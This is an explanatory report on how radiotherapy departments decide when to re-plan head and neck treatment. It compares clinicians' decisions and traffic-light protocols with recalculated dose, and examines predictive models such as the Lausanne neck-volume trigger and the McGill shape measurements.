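# Clinician judgement and predictive models in deciding when to re-plan radiotherapy: benefits, risks and accountability

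## What is being decided, and who decides it now?

Radiotherapy treats cancer with beams of high-energy radiation that cross in the tumour, so the dose is higher there than in the surrounding tissue. Staff plan a course of treatment from one scan and deliver it over several weeks. Tumours shrink and patients lose weight in that time, so a plan that fitted well in the first week may fit badly by the fourth. Re-planning means making a new plan during the course because the anatomy has changed. Clinicians call the wider practice adaptive radiotherapy.

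Therapists, physicists and doctors now decide who gets a new plan, largely by looking at scans. Several research groups are building predictive models that would prompt the decision or make it. Most of the direct evidence concerns head and neck cancer, and much of it comes from small retrospective studies at single hospitals.

### From the planning scan to the treatment couch

A patient with throat cancer might be prescribed 70 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) in 35 fractions, or treatment sessions. At five fractions a week, treatment takes seven weeks. Before the first session, staff mould a plastic mask to the patient's face and neck to hold the head in the same position each day. They then take the planning CT, the scan they use to calculate the original plan.

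On that scan the radiation oncologist, the doctor in charge of the treatment, outlines the target volume, which is the tumour and its likely spread plus a margin for error. This region must receive the prescribed dose. The outlines also cover the organs at risk, healthy tissues whose dose must stay under a limit, such as the spinal cord, the brainstem and the parotid glands, which make saliva. Modern machines shape the beam as they rotate around the patient, and the dose falls steeply at the edge of the target volume. This spares the organs at risk, but it also means that a gland that drifts a few millimetres towards the tumour may receive a much higher dose.

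When the patient comes for treatment, therapists take a cone-beam CT (CBCT), a lower-quality scan made on the treatment machine. They then shift the couch until the bones line up with those on the planning CT. Many centres do this every day. *Evaluating synthetic CT from deformable registration in directed adaptive radiotherapy* explains that this is not enough, because imaging just before treatment removes most of the error from posture, but moving the couch cannot correct for tissue the patient has lost. The paper cites a series of 40 head and neck patients in which anatomical changes altered the transmission of treatment beams by more than 5% in about 37%.

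### What a changed body does to the dose

Sore mouths and throats make it hard for head and neck cancer patients to eat during treatment, and almost 80% of them lose weight, according to the review *Adaptive radiotherapy for head and neck cancer* (Nuyts, Bollen and colleagues, 2024). Across the studies reviewed, the median change was between 6.5% and 10% of body weight, and individual patients ranged from a 5.6% gain to a 24.7% loss.

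Thinner tissue absorbs less of the beam, so more dose reaches whatever lies behind it. The mask, moulded to a fuller face, also begins to fit loosely. *Quantification of head and neck cancer patients' anatomical changes during radiotherapy* (Rios-Ibacache, Manalad and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences at McGill University in Montreal, where the head moves inside the loose mask, positioning becomes difficult, and the doses to the brainstem and spinal cord can change. In some patients the skin draws in so far that part of the target volume the oncologist drew lies in air.

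The tumour changes too. Nuyts and colleagues cite a prospective study in which the primary tumour lost a median of 1.8% of its volume per treatment day and had shrunk by about 70% at the end. It shrank unevenly, so its centre moved by a median of 3.3 mm. The parotid glands also shrink and move inwards, towards the high dose. Across the studies in the review, the average dose to these glands was 0.9 to 5 Gy above plan. Only 30% to 65% of patients had any such rise, so the averages understate the rise in those patients. In one series of 11 patients, the mean increase was 3 Gy, but 45% of the patients had increases of up to 7 Gy.

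The effect on the target volume is less clear. Most studies in the review found differences of under 1% to 2% between planned and delivered dose, while some older ones found larger losses, such as a 2 Gy drop in the minimum dose. The dose to the spinal cord typically rises by 2 to 4 Gy, which usually leaves the maximum below the accepted limit of 45 to 48 Gy. But *Evaluating the dosimetric effect of treatment-induced changes* reports a patient whose plan allowed a maximum of 46.2 Gy to the cord and who received 54.1 Gy because of anatomical change.

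The harm is usually extra dose to salivary tissue and is rarely dangerous. Two patients who have lost the same amount of weight may need different decisions, depending on what lies next to the target volume and how close the original plan was to its limits.

### Who looks at the scan, and who decides

A department can re-plan at fixed intervals or wait for a trigger, which is a rule or model output that starts a review or a re-plan. Most of the routine practice in these studies uses triggers. Schaly, Kempe and colleagues (2017) describe the chain of review at their cancer centre in London, Ontario, in unusual detail in *Using gamma index to flag changes in anatomy during image-guided radiation therapy*.

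Therapists there check for changes on CBCT scans, which they take twice a week for most head and neck patients and daily when a critical organ lies close to the high-dose region. They call a physicist if the body's outer contour differs from the planning CT by 1 cm or more over roughly a quarter of the machine's rotation arc. The physicist reviews images from several days to see whether the change is a trend. The physicist and a specialist therapist then consider the contour, the target volume, the planned maximum dose to the spinal cord and other critical organs, and the fit of the mask, and decide whether to recommend a new CT to the oncologist.

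If the patient has a new CT, the physicist copies the original beams and contours onto it and recalculates the dose. If the dose looks substantially higher than planned, or a critical organ is receiving too much, the oncologist reviews the calculation and decides whether to re-plan. Otherwise the original plan stays in use, and the therapists use the new scan as their reference for positioning.

The decision to re-plan is therefore several smaller ones: whether to mention a change, review it, re-scan the patient, and make a new plan. In London, nobody calculates a dose until after the re-scan. This seems to be normal. According to *Criteria for Verification and Replanning Based on the Adaptive Radiotherapy Protocol*, departments in most countries either decide from the images or use dedicated tools to calculate the dose actually delivered, though using these tools is less common and more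 expensive. The tools may rely on deformable registration, which is software that warps one scan to match another so that contours and dose can be transferred between them. They may also need a synthetic CT, a CT-like image made from the treatment-day scan for calculating dose.

Many departments give their therapists a traffic-light protocol, a colour-coded guide by which they grade visible change and decide whom to tell. The Netherlands Cancer Institute's *XVI Protocols* (2022) reproduce the one that the institute used until 2019:

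| Level | What the therapist does | When treatment may continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Nothing | At once |
| Yellow | Emails the oncologist | At once, without a reply |
| Orange | Emails the treating oncologist or a back-up colleague | The next fraction needs a reply first |
| Red | Consults the oncologist immediately | This fraction waits for the consultation |

For head and neck patients, the criteria are distances and positions that a therapist can read off the screen. One is the air gap under the bolus (a sheet of tissue-like material laid on the skin), measured in half-centimetre bands from 0.5 cm to more than 2 cm. The threshold is 2 cm for a change in outer contour and 1.5 cm for a shrinking tumour near a critical organ. Therapists grade swelling and tumour growth by whether the tissue is still inside the target volume, only just inside it, or outside it. For contour change,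 London's therapists call a physicist at half the Dutch distance, though the two thresholds may not trigger the same action.

Alerting an oncologist and waiting for a decision took everyone a lot of time, so the Dutch institute has since introduced a "take action" protocol, under which the therapists choose the response as well as spotting the change. The published examples cover prostate, bladder, breast and pelvic treatments. If a pelvic patient's contour has changed by more than 2 cm, the therapists re-evaluate it at the next two sessions. If the change persists at the third session, they follow a flow chart and either request a dose recalculation or take no action, depending on how many fractions remain. The protocol involves no model, and the institute describes the move to it as "a significant shift in responsibility".

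Sousa, Jourani and colleagues, in *Re-planning assessment in head and neck cancer radiotherapy*, measured the workload created by a traffic-light protocol in their Brussels department. Between February 2018 and September 2020, the department logged 807 review orders for 266 patients, about three per patient. Of these orders, 87% needed no further action, 77 led to a new CT and 24 led to a new plan. Half of the 24 new plans started from a yellow alert, which does not require a reply in the Dutch scheme.

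### The reasons that staff record

At McGill, staff tick boxes in the electronic record to say why a patient needs a new plan. Rios-Ibacache and colleagues reviewed the records of 75 re-planned patients and found that weight loss was the most common reason, recorded for 70.7%. Change in skin separation (the thickness of the body between two points on the skin) was recorded for 13.3%. Target volume in air, skin reaction or swelling, and a loose mask were each recorded for 10.7%, and change in the target volume for 8.0%. Some patients had more than one reason, and several of these reasons surely describe the same event in different ways.

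Reports from other centres are similar. Of 20 re-planned patients in London, 13 had lost weight, four had positioning problems, two had swelling, and one had a tumour that responded early. *A simple and interpretable method to predict head and neck offline adaptation* (Flühmann, Guyer and colleagues, 2026), from Lausanne, reports that the decision often starts with a therapist noticing a poorly fitting mask, and that the process depends on the operator.

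These reasons do not match the dose studies. The review by Nuyts and colleagues suggests that most of the dose error falls on organs at risk, especially the parotid glands. Yet in Brussels, 15 of the 24 re-plans were done to protect target volume coverage and only four because of a possible extra dose to organs at risk. A plausible explanation is that clinicians can easily see on a CBCT when a target volume sticks out of the skin, whereas a 3 Gy rise in dose to a parotid gland has to be calculated.

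### How often centres re-plan, and what it costs them

Re-planning rates differ widely between centres. McGill re-planned 137 of 362 eligible patients (37.8%), and Rios-Ibacache and colleagues cite rates from 4.5% to 49.3% in the literature. *Protocolised way to cope with anatomical changes in head & neck cancer* (van Beek, Jonker and colleagues, 2019) reports 10% at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, and the Brussels numbers work out at about 9%. Rates also differ between proton centres, whose beams are more sensitive to changes in tissue. *Optimizing quality assurance CT schedules during adaptive proton therapy* reports 34% of 97 head and neck patients, while *Retrospective analysis of adaptation frequencies and factors* reports 13%.

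Some of this spread must come from differences between patients. Van Beek and colleagues found that patients who also had chemotherapy were the most likely to need a new plan, and centres treat different numbers of these patients. But a tenfold range is hard to explain by case mix alone, and there is no agreed standard for when to re-plan.

A department's re-planning rate depends partly on patients' need and partly on how many staff are available at the time. For *UK adaptive radiotherapy practices for head and neck cancer patients*, Lee, Schettino and Nisbet (2020) sent a questionnaire to all 67 British radiotherapy centres and received replies from 31. Of those, 56% adapted treatment for between 10 and 20 patients a year, usually in the third or fourth week. Centres with low rates gave lack of staff as their main reason. Rios-Ibacache and colleagues say that workload and economic factors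 can delay a re-plan until it is absolutely necessary, and they acknowledge that some of the patients McGill did not re-plan may have needed it.

Re-planning repeats most of the original preparation. The patient returns to the CT scanner and may need a new mask. Someone redraws or corrects the contours of the target volume and the organs at risk, a planner produces a new plan, and a physicist checks it before the machine can deliver it. Staff have to fit this work around planning for new patients.

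Treatment goes on in the meantime, usually with the old plan. For one patient in London, described by Schaly and colleagues, the mismatch with the first scans became systematic at fraction 16, staff ordered the new CT at fraction 22, and the old plan remained in use up to and including fraction 25. At McGill the request came at fraction 13 on average, and the re-planned patients had received an average of 18 fractions. If those 18 were all given on the old plan, the lag was about a week. Delay matters because a new plan can correct only the fractions that are left, so a patient who gets one too late to help has also missed an adaptation. *Optimizing Treatment Precision*, a review on anal cancer, warns that staff also end up "chasing" an anatomy that has changed again by the time the new plan is ready.

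The process described so far is offline adaptation, in which staff re-plan between sessions. In online adaptation, they re-plan during the session, while the patient is on the couch. Software drafts contours on that day's image and computes a plan to fit them, then staff correct and approve the result. This removes the delay, but staff have to do the re-planning work at every session. An online prostate session on a machine with a built-in MRI scanner takes 45 minutes on average, compared with 10 to 15 for an ordinary session, according to *Feasibility of reusing online-generated treatment plans for adaptive radiotherapy in prostate cancer*. The same paper reports that about 6% of patients in high- and middle-income countries receive online adaptation. For nearly all other patients, someone has to decide whether an offline re-plan is worth the extra work.

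### Four degrees of handover

A model could take over that decision to different degrees, and claims about "AI deciding" tend to blur them.

1. The model flags. It marks a patient as changed, and staff carry out their usual review.
2. The model recommends. It proposes a re-scan or a new plan, and nothing happens until a clinician agrees.
3. The model decides unless overridden. The re-scan goes into the diary, or the old plan continues, unless someone steps in.
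4. The model decides alone.

The London alert began as a way to flag changes in a patient's anatomy. It compares each CBCT with the first and raises an alarm when three scores in a row are at or below a threshold. In *Alert system for monitoring changes in patient anatomy during radiation therapy*, Schaly, Kempe and colleagues (2021) tested it on 77 patients with prospectively collected scans, and recorded when therapists asked for a review and when staff re-scanned or re-planned. The McGill model is at an earlier stage. Its developers offer it as a decision aid and a second check, and they want a larger dataset and patients from another hospital before it goes into planning software. Flühmann and colleagues also present their method as decision support.

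Online systems have reached the level of recommendation, though for a slightly different decision. They propose the contours and the plan, and a person accepts them. In *Cone beam computed tomography guided online adaptive radiotherapy for cervical Cancer*, therapists lead the session using their own traffic-light protocol, and at a red mark they stop and consult an oncologist or physicist. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* covers one department's first year with AI-driven online adaptation. A doctor was still closely involved in the decision there, and the top-ranked risk was that the physician who knows the patient would be away and a colleague would have to take over.

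When one of these systems flags a patient, staff still decide whether to re-plan. They may not review the patients it does not flag. In the workflow that Schaly and colleagues proposed in 2017, the software compares scans in the background, replacing the staff's offline review, and an oncologist, physicist or specialist therapist makes "a quick check" of any alert. They write that the most time would be saved on cases that obviously need no action. But if staff save that time by no longer reviewing those cases, the software alone decides that the old plan continues, unless a therapist happens to notice something while lining up the bones.

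The alert's secondary purpose in the paper is to act as a safeguard on human judgement, which works only if people keep making the judgement. Two departments could buy the same software and both call it decision support, but if one wants to save work and the other wants a check on its staff's judgement, they could hand over quite different amounts of the decision.

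## How well do clinicians pick the patients who need a new plan?

A patient who gets a new plan cannot also finish treatment on the old one, so most studies judge the clinician's decision against calculated dose. The researchers take a scan from a treatment day, recalculate the dose the original plan would deliver, and check whether it is still close to what the oncologist intended. Very few groups have compared real decisions with dose in this way, and their patient series are small.

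### Decisions compared with dose

The most direct comparison comes from the National Cancer Centre Singapore. In *Evaluating clinical triggers and replanning decisions in head and neck radiotherapy*, Lee, Ong and Sin (2026) reviewed 32 patients who had curative treatment between January 2024 and September 2025. Staff had re-planned 17 of them because of anatomical change. For each patient, the researchers took one CBCT from about mid-course (median fraction 16), warped the planning CT to match it, and recalculated the original plan on the resulting synthetic CT. They counted a plan as failed if less than 95% of the target volume received the full prescribed dose, or if less than 99% received at least 93% of that dose.

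| Staff's decision | Plan had failed | Plan had not failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-planned | 8 | 9 |
| Not re-planned | 1 | 14 |

Clinicians' decisions about re-planning matched the dose findings in 22 of the 32 patients (69%). Nine patients may have had a new plan without needing one, and clinicians missed one failed plan. Their decisions did reflect a real difference in dose. In the low-dose part of the target volume, the dose reaching 99% of the tissue averaged 81% of the prescription in re-planned patients and 99% in the others.

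In the table, clinicians' decisions have a sensitivity of 89% (they caught eight of nine failures) and a specificity of 61%. The sensitivity is probably a large overestimate, because over half of these patients had a new plan, whereas departments in Brussels and Amsterdam re-plan about one in ten. Suppose a department re-plans ten patients in every 100 and the Singapore proportions hold. About five of the ten would have a failed plan, but so would one in 15 of the other 90, which is six patients. Clinicians would then catch fewer than half of the failures. This estimate is very uncertain because the figure that matters most for safety, the failure rate among patients who kept their original plan, is based on one failure in 15 patients. The true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 30%.

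The group does not describe that patient, but the averages allow a guess at the dose. Among the 15 patients who stayed on the old plan, the dose reaching 99% of the high-dose target volume averaged 94.9% of the prescription, with a spread of ±16.8. Fourteen of the 15 had passed, so the one failure has to account for nearly all of that spread, and a value of about 35% would produce it. If so, the plan fell far short for this patient. The low dose could still have been in a strip of safety margin that ended up in air when the patient lost weight, which would matter much less than an underdosed tumour.

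The nine possibly unnecessary re-plans are also hard to interpret. The definition of failure covers only the target volume, so a re-plan that staff made to spare a parotid gland or the spinal cord would look unnecessary. This may explain some of the nine, but perhaps not most, since staff in Brussels seldom re-planned for that reason. A plan that passes at fraction 16 can also fail at fraction 22, and clinicians who see a patient steadily losing weight may reasonably re-plan before it fails.

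The calculated dose also has errors. In *Dose calculations on CBCT*, a talk at the same European congress, Malone (2026) put the uncertainty at roughly 1% to 5% for each step of the calculation, compounding across steps. He argued that a difference of 1 to 2 Gy on a 50 Gy prescription may be noise. The Singapore threshold is exactly the prescribed dose, so a 1% error could move a patient from one column of the table to the other.

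How far these disagreements count against the clinicians depends on whether the researchers trust the clinicians or the software. At Leiden University Medical Center, Warmerdam, Crama and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-automated quantitative workflow for offline plan adaptation in head and neck radiotherapy*, ran a similar calculation on 15 patients whom staff had already re-planned. The software agreed with the staff in 12 cases, and the researchers counted the other three as misses by the software. In the Singapore study, a re-plan that the dose did not support counted as a possible error by the clinicians. Neither study followed the patients to find out which judgement was right. The Leiden study also included no patients whom staff had left on the old plan, so it cannot show how often staff miss a patient who needs a new one.

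Callens, Van Riet and colleagues (2026), at Leuven in Belgium, studied 22 patients with locally advanced lung cancer in ECLAIR, a prospective trial of adaptive radiotherapy. For *Does the traffic light protocol capture dose deviations?*, they automatically calculated dose on the patients' daily CBCTs, covering 604 fractions. They compared the dose at each session and the running total with the original plan, and related the results to the colours therapists had assigned under the traffic-light protocol. Daily data can distinguish a lasting change from a deviation on a single day, which the Singapore design cannot do with one scan per patient. The comparison tests the therapists' flags, but not what the oncologist decides after seeing them.

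The flag needs testing because its colour describes anatomy. Callens (2026) points out in *To adapt or not adapt* that an orange or red code contains no information about dose, so the oncologist has to guess whether the visible change matters.

### A flag that did no better than chance

The Tom Baker Cancer Centre in Calgary had been using an even simpler flag. Therapists compared each head and neck patient's outer contour on the CBCT, taken about every five fractions, with the contour on the planning CT. If the contours differed by more than 1.5 cm at any point, the therapists sent the patient to a physicist, who decided with the oncologist whether to refit the mask, re-scan or re-plan. *Framework for the quantitative assessment of adaptive radiation therapy protocols* (Weppler, Quon and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this flag picked out the patients that oncologists would want to re-plan.

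The researchers first surveyed head and neck oncologists in Calgary and elsewhere in Canada, asking how far the dose at a single session would have to depart from each planning goal before they would want a new plan. Five replied. The researchers took the median answer for each goal and sorted the results into major violations, such as lost target coverage or too much dose to the spinal cord, and minor ones, such as extra dose to a parotid gland.

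They then made synthetic CTs from 106 CBCTs of 15 patients and recalculated the dose on each. The sensitivities and specificities below are calculated from their counts for major violations.

| Violations counted | Scans with a violation | Sensitivity of the flag | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any major violation | 69 | 26% | 78% |
| Any, ignoring the target's safety margin | 18 | 0% | 70% |
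| Target coverage, with the margin | 64 | 28% | 81% |
| Target coverage, without the margin | 8 | 0% | 73% |
| Spinal cord, brainstem and optic structures | 10 | 0% | 74% |

The rule flagged 26 of the 106 scans and caught 26% of those with major violations, about what random flagging would have caught. Major violations were present in 69% of flagged scans and 64% of unflagged ones. A therapist who followed the rule correctly would therefore have given the oncologist almost no information about whether the plan still met these criteria.

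All 15 patients had triggered the flag at some point, which biases the result in the flag's favour. Adding patients who were never flagged could only lower its sensitivity, although it would probably raise its specificity.

Weppler and colleagues attribute the failure to the flag's origin in older treatment techniques, where the main worry was the extra dose that comes with weight loss. For example, a neck 15 cm across that loses 1.5 cm all round receives about 5% more dose at its centre. The surveyed oncologists, however, worried more about the tumour shifting relative to the bones that therapists use to position the patient. In one patient, the dose broke the criteria from the first fraction, while the tumour was swelling, but the contour flag did not come up until fraction 23. In ten of the 15 patients, the notes gave a badly positioned shoulder as the cause of the flag.

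Lee and colleagues, in Singapore, propose an early review when the contour changes by 10 mm or more, because the re-planned patients had changed by 10.7 mm on average and the others by 7.2 mm. But that comparison shows which changes prompt clinicians to act, and nine of the 17 patients for whom they acted had no plan failure. Weppler and colleagues do not expect a lower threshold, such as 1 cm, to fix a flag that measures the wrong thing.

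The flagged patients in Calgary raise more doubt about the clinicians' judgement than about the flag. The treating staff re-planned none of the 15. They did not have the dose calculations, and they saw no change large enough to affect the treatment as a whole, which they defined as a deviation of more than 5% over all 33 fractions. When the researchers later estimated the dose over the whole course, they concluded that re-planning 12 of the 15 might have improved every major violation. The gain would have depended on each patient's anatomy and on how early the new plan was ready. The other three had been flagged too late for a new plan to help much.

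The survey may also be unreliable. Applied literally, the five oncologists' answers would call for a new plan on 65% of these scans, which no department could do and few oncologists would want. Most of these scans break only the limits for the safety margin, which exists to absorb such changes. Leaving out those limits reduces the share to 17%. The oncologists may have set stricter limits on the form than they would apply in the clinic, so some of the apparent misses may reflect their survey answers rather than poor care.

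### What therapists notice

Dose studies start with patients whom somebody has already selected. The best source on how staff across a whole department make that selection is a chart review from the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, *Patterns of practice of adaptive re-planning for anatomic variances during cone-beam CT*. Stankiewicz, Li and colleagues (2019) searched a year of emails in which therapists had reported unexpected changes on CBCT, and added cases from the planning and treatment records.

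The centre treated 4,207 patients with daily CBCT in 2015. Staff recorded 287 unexpected changes in 261 of them (6.2%). Treatment simply continued in 207 cases, and continued after a new CT in another 21. Staff re-planned 59 patients, 1.4% of the total. Therapists usually noticed the change early enough to act, at a median of fraction 8 in longer courses.

The proportion of reports that led to a new plan was 48% for sarcoma, 21% for head and neck cancer and 13% for lung cancer. Lung patients accounted for the most reports, partly because air makes changes in the chest easy to see. None of the 21 reports of fluid in the lungs or sinuses led to a new plan, and Stankiewicz and colleagues suggest that therapists could stop reporting it for this purpose. They also note that sarcoma and head and neck, which had higher re-plan rates, were the sites whose instructions gave therapists a measured threshold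 of 1 cm.

Therapists also caught problems unrelated to re-planning, and reporting an abnormal scan to a doctor can prompt a discussion about whether to treat the patient at all. Ten of the patients they reported stopped radiotherapy altogether. In seven of these, the scan showed changes consistent with deterioration, and treatment ended within two days.

The review could not include changes that therapists missed or chose not to report, but a comparison with other centres gives indirect reason to suspect there were some. Toronto made unscheduled new plans for no more than 4% of patients with each type of cancer, including head and neck, while the departments described earlier re-planned between 9% and 38% of their head and neck patients. Either Toronto left patients on plans that other centres would have changed, or the other centres make many new plans that Toronto would consider unnecessary.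 Differences in margins and scheduled re-planning could explain part of the gap.

Scheduled scans partly test how well clinicians spot the patients who need a new plan. *Improved adaptive radiotherapy to adjust for anatomical alterations during curative treatment* describes a lung cancer series in which every patient was due a control CT during the course, and staff could order one sooner. Staff ordered early scans for eight patients and re-planned five of them. The other three had visible fluid or tumour shrinkage that broke no dose limits. Six of the 14 new plans in the series came from the scheduled scan, so a department that waited for someone to raise a concern might have made those plans later or not at all.

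### Would another clinician decide the same?

If two competent clinicians often disagree about the same scan, at least one of them is sometimes wrong. There is little evidence on how often they disagree. *Patterns of practice for adaptive and real-time radiation therapy (POP-ART RT)*, a survey of 177 centres, found that over half adapted plans ad hoc and fewer than a third used specific protocols, which leaves plenty of room for personal judgement. No study discussed here gave several clinicians the same head and neck scans and asked each whether to re-plan. The nearest is a study of MRI-guided pancreatic treatment, which Stankiewicz and colleagues cite as evidence that decisions differ more between observers when they judge images by eye alone.

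High agreement between therapists and oncologists in routine practice can be misleading. Under the Polish protocol described in *Criteria for Verification and Replanning Based on the Adaptive Radiotherapy Protocol*, therapists should refer a patient when the contour has moved by more than 3 mm on three or four scans in a row. Oncologists approved all 82 re-plans that therapists recommended, but the study included only patients who had a new plan, so any referral that an oncologist turned down would have been left out.

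A better-designed test comes from a related task in cervical cancer. The womb moves as the bladder fills, so some departments prepare two to five plans for different bladder sizes and choose one at each session. For *Inter‐observer variability in library plan selection on iterative CBCT and synthetic CT* (2023), de Hond, van Haaren and colleagues asked four therapists, an oncologist and a physicist in Eindhoven to choose plans separately for 12 patients. On ordinary CBCTs, all six chose the same plan for 29% of sessions. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.47.

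The six observers then met, discussed their differences and wrote guidelines. Two months later, kappa was 0.58 on CBCT. On synthetic CTs, which show the anatomy more clearly, it had risen from 0.50 to 0.77. The observers reported no hesitation in about 60% of cases both times, so clear rules and better images seem to reduce disagreement even when people do not feel more confident. The higher agreement does not show that their choices became more accurate, because the study defined the "correct" plan as the median choice of the same six people.

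Choosing between ready-made plans is easier than deciding whether to re-plan, because clinicians don't have to weigh several days of extra work against an uncertain benefit and can choose again at the next session. They could well disagree more about re-planning.

Staff also disagree about what a good plan is. In *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment Among Radiation Oncologists*, observers in one department asked for very different improvements to the same plans. When an oncologist and a physicist assessed plans a second time, their requests matched their earlier ones in only 28% and 46% of cases, respectively. Since specialists can differ this much about an initial plan, some of their disagreement about re-planning may have little to do with how they read the CBCT.

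### What a dose limit leaves out

Clinicians can reasonably reply to these studies that a broken dose limit is only one part of the decision. The most obvious omission is the number of sessions left. Suppose a gland receives 0.1 Gy too much at every session. A new plan could spare it 2 Gy if 20 sessions were left, but only 0.4 Gy if four were left. The dose calculation for a single day would look the same in both cases. Calgary's staff could choose to watch a patient who had fewer than about five sessions left, and an analysis that scores each scan separately would count that as an error.

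The patient's condition also matters. *Dose variations in tumor volumes and organs at risk during IMRT* lists it with changes in dose as a factor that could determine the need for a new plan. A patient who has to undergo the extra scan and mask fitting may be in pain and struggling to swallow. A patient who has stopped tolerating treatment may need a feeding tube or a break more than a better dose distribution. In palliative treatment, where the aim is to relieve symptoms, a small loss of target coverage may not be worth correcting.

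Some departments have made this reasoning their policy. The cancer centre in Wellington, New Zealand, had no general rule for re-scanning or re-planning, because the effect of a change depends so much on the patient and the plan. Instead, a team there reviewed each patient's images every week, according to *Validation of Varian’s SmartAdapt® deformable image registration algorithm for clinical application*. Clinicians using this kind of judgement can also decide to re-plan when the dose does not require it, for instance when the mask has become so loose that staff no longer trust the patient's position from day to day.

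Hardly anyone has shown that clinicians do this weighing well, which weakens the defence. The defence cannot easily explain Calgary, where ten of the 15 patients were flagged because of a shoulder and staff had no dose estimate to weigh against the other considerations. Toronto's figures do not strongly support it either. Staff there re-planned palliative patients about as often as those treated for cure, although one might expect treatment intent to make a large difference. The two groups had different cancers, so the comparison is rough.

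The records don't show how well clinicians pick patients for re-planning. Stankiewicz and colleagues found that staff in Toronto rarely wrote down why they had re-planned a patient or kept the existing plan, and concluded that the decisions could not be reviewed for consistency. McGill's tick-boxes are an improvement, and Rios-Ibacache and colleagues note that staff can add free text. But the boxes list reasons for making a new plan, and none covers remaining fractions, frailty or the patient's wishes. It may be hard to tell afterwards whether an oncologist looked at the scan and decided to wait, or never saw it.

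## How do models predict re-planning without recalculating the dose?

Calculating dose on treatment-day scans is laborious and imprecise, so several groups instead use simpler measurements, such as neck size or how far a scan differs from an earlier one, to predict which patients need a new plan. Most of these models learn from clinicians' past decisions, so at best they reach the same decisions sooner and more consistently.

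### The volume of the neck

Flühmann and colleagues in Lausanne published the simplest of these models in October 2026. They studied 21 head and neck patients treated on a machine that takes a CT scan at every session. Oncologists had re-planned treatment for 14 of them between fractions 9 and 27 because of mask fit and weight loss.

The software lines up each daily scan with the planning CT by the bones. It then places a box around the neck, with the same size and position on all of a patient's scans. The box is as wide as the head at eye level plus 2.5 cm on each side, with 1 cm added behind. This takes in the whole neck but leaves out most of the shoulders and back, which lie differently on the couch from day to day. The software outlines the skin, measures the volume of the patient inside the box, and compares it with the volume on the planning CT:

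ΔVₖ = (Vₖ − V₀) / V₀

Here Vₖ is the volume at fraction k and V₀ is the volume on the planning CT. A neck that has shrunk from 2,000 ml to 1,940 ml has a ΔV of −3%.

From fraction 5 onwards, the model calculates three numbers after each scan:

- the current loss, which is the mean of the last two values of ΔV
- the short-term trend, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to the last five values
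- the long-term trend, which is the slope of a line fitted to all the values so far.

The model flags the patient at the first fraction where the current loss is below −2.11%, the short-term trend is below −0.45% per fraction, and the long-term trend is below −0.1% per fraction. Using several scans for each number keeps one bad outline from triggering the flag.

In an invented example (the series and arithmetic are not from the paper), a patient's ΔV over the first eight fractions is −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.6, −1.0, −1.6, −2.2 and −2.8%.

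| Fraction | Current loss (below −2.11%) | Short-term trend (below −0.45%) | Long-term trend (below −0.1%) | Flag? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | −0.80% | −0.22% | −0.22% | No |
| 6 | −1.30% | −0.35% | −0.29% | No |
| 7 | −1.90% | −0.48% | −0.35% | No |
| 8 | −2.50% | −0.56% | −0.40% | Yes |

At fraction 7 this patient already meets both trend conditions, but the neck has not yet lost enough volume. One session later it has.

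A second invented patient loses a steady 0.3% of neck volume at every fraction. The current loss passes its threshold at fraction 8, and the long-term trend is three times as steep as it needs to be. But the short-term trend never reaches −0.45%, so the model never flags this patient, even though the neck has lost 9% of its volume by fraction 30. The model would also never flag a patient who steadily loses 0.44% per fraction, but at fraction 6 it would flag one who steadily loses 0.46% per fraction.

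Real measurements are noisier than this. If the daily volumes varied at random by about half a percentage point, the second patient's short-term trend would fall below the threshold at roughly one fraction in six. The model would then probably flag the patient eventually, but the timing would depend on measurement error. Requiring rapid recent loss makes sense if the aim is to ignore patients who have lost some volume and then stabilised, but less sense for patients whose loss is slow and continuous. The fitting used only 14 re-planned patients, so it may have included few such cases.

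The long-term trend matters mainly late in the course. A third invented patient keeps a constant volume for 20 fractions and then loses 0.6% per fraction. The patient meets the first two conditions at fraction 25 but the third only at fraction 27. This delay fits the reasoning of Flühmann and colleagues, who include the long-term trend because a recent loss may not justify a new plan when few fractions remain.

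### How well the Lausanne model did

Because there were only 21 patients, the group used leave-one-out cross-validation, setting the thresholds on 20 patients and testing them on the remaining one until every patient had been the test case. The model flagged 13 of the 14 re-planned patients, a sensitivity of 93% (the paper calls it recall), and did not flag six of the seven others, a specificity of 86%. It flagged 77% of the 13 early, which must mean ten patients, on average 8.4 fractions before the oncologists decided to re-plan. The other three flags came on the day of the decision or up to five fractions later. The group still counted these as correct because the decision date is only a rough guide to when the anatomy changed.

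The counts are too small to say much about accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity (13 out of 14) runs from 66% to nearly 100%, and for specificity (six out of seven) from 42% to nearly 100%. The results probably also overstate the model's accuracy. The group compared up to 112 versions, which differed in the features they used and in the penalties for late, missed and false flags, and chose the one that did best on these same 21 patients. They then refitted it to all 21 to get the final thresholds, and acknowledge that they had no independent patients to test them on.

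The box may also cause problems in live use, because its height depends on the shortest coverage among all of a patient's daily scans, including those not yet taken. The planning CT must also include the eyes, which serve as a landmark, and the model can miss changes inside the neck that don't move the skin.

Even if the accuracy holds up, many flags will be false where re-planning is less common. Two-thirds of the Lausanne patients had a re-plan. In a department that re-plans one patient in ten, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about nine correct flags and 13 false ones per 100 patients. That could be acceptable if a flag only prompts a therapist to take a second look, but not if it means booking a new CT.

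The model's high agreement with the oncologists is less impressive because they had acted on mask fit and weight loss, both of which go with a shrinking neck. The model still has practical advantages. It needs no synthetic CT, deformable registration or dose calculation, and staff can check its result by looking at the skin outline and see which of the three conditions a patient has met. The model runs in planning software whose maker partly funded the study and employs two of its authors.

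The average volume change differed significantly between the two groups of patients from fraction 6 onwards, except at fraction 8, and this early difference may be the more useful finding. The McGill researchers found much the same with other scanners and far more patients.

### Forty-three measurements at McGill

Rios-Ibacache and colleagues took a random sample of 75 re-planned patients and 75 who had finished on the original plan. Their software calculated 43 shape measurements from each CBCT, in six groups: the body outline, the mask, the target volume, the jawbone, the neck, and the area under the jaw. Some are sizes, such as neck volume, and others are distances, such as the average gap between the skin and the mask. The software also calculated how fast each measurement was changing and how much it differed from its value on the planning CT.

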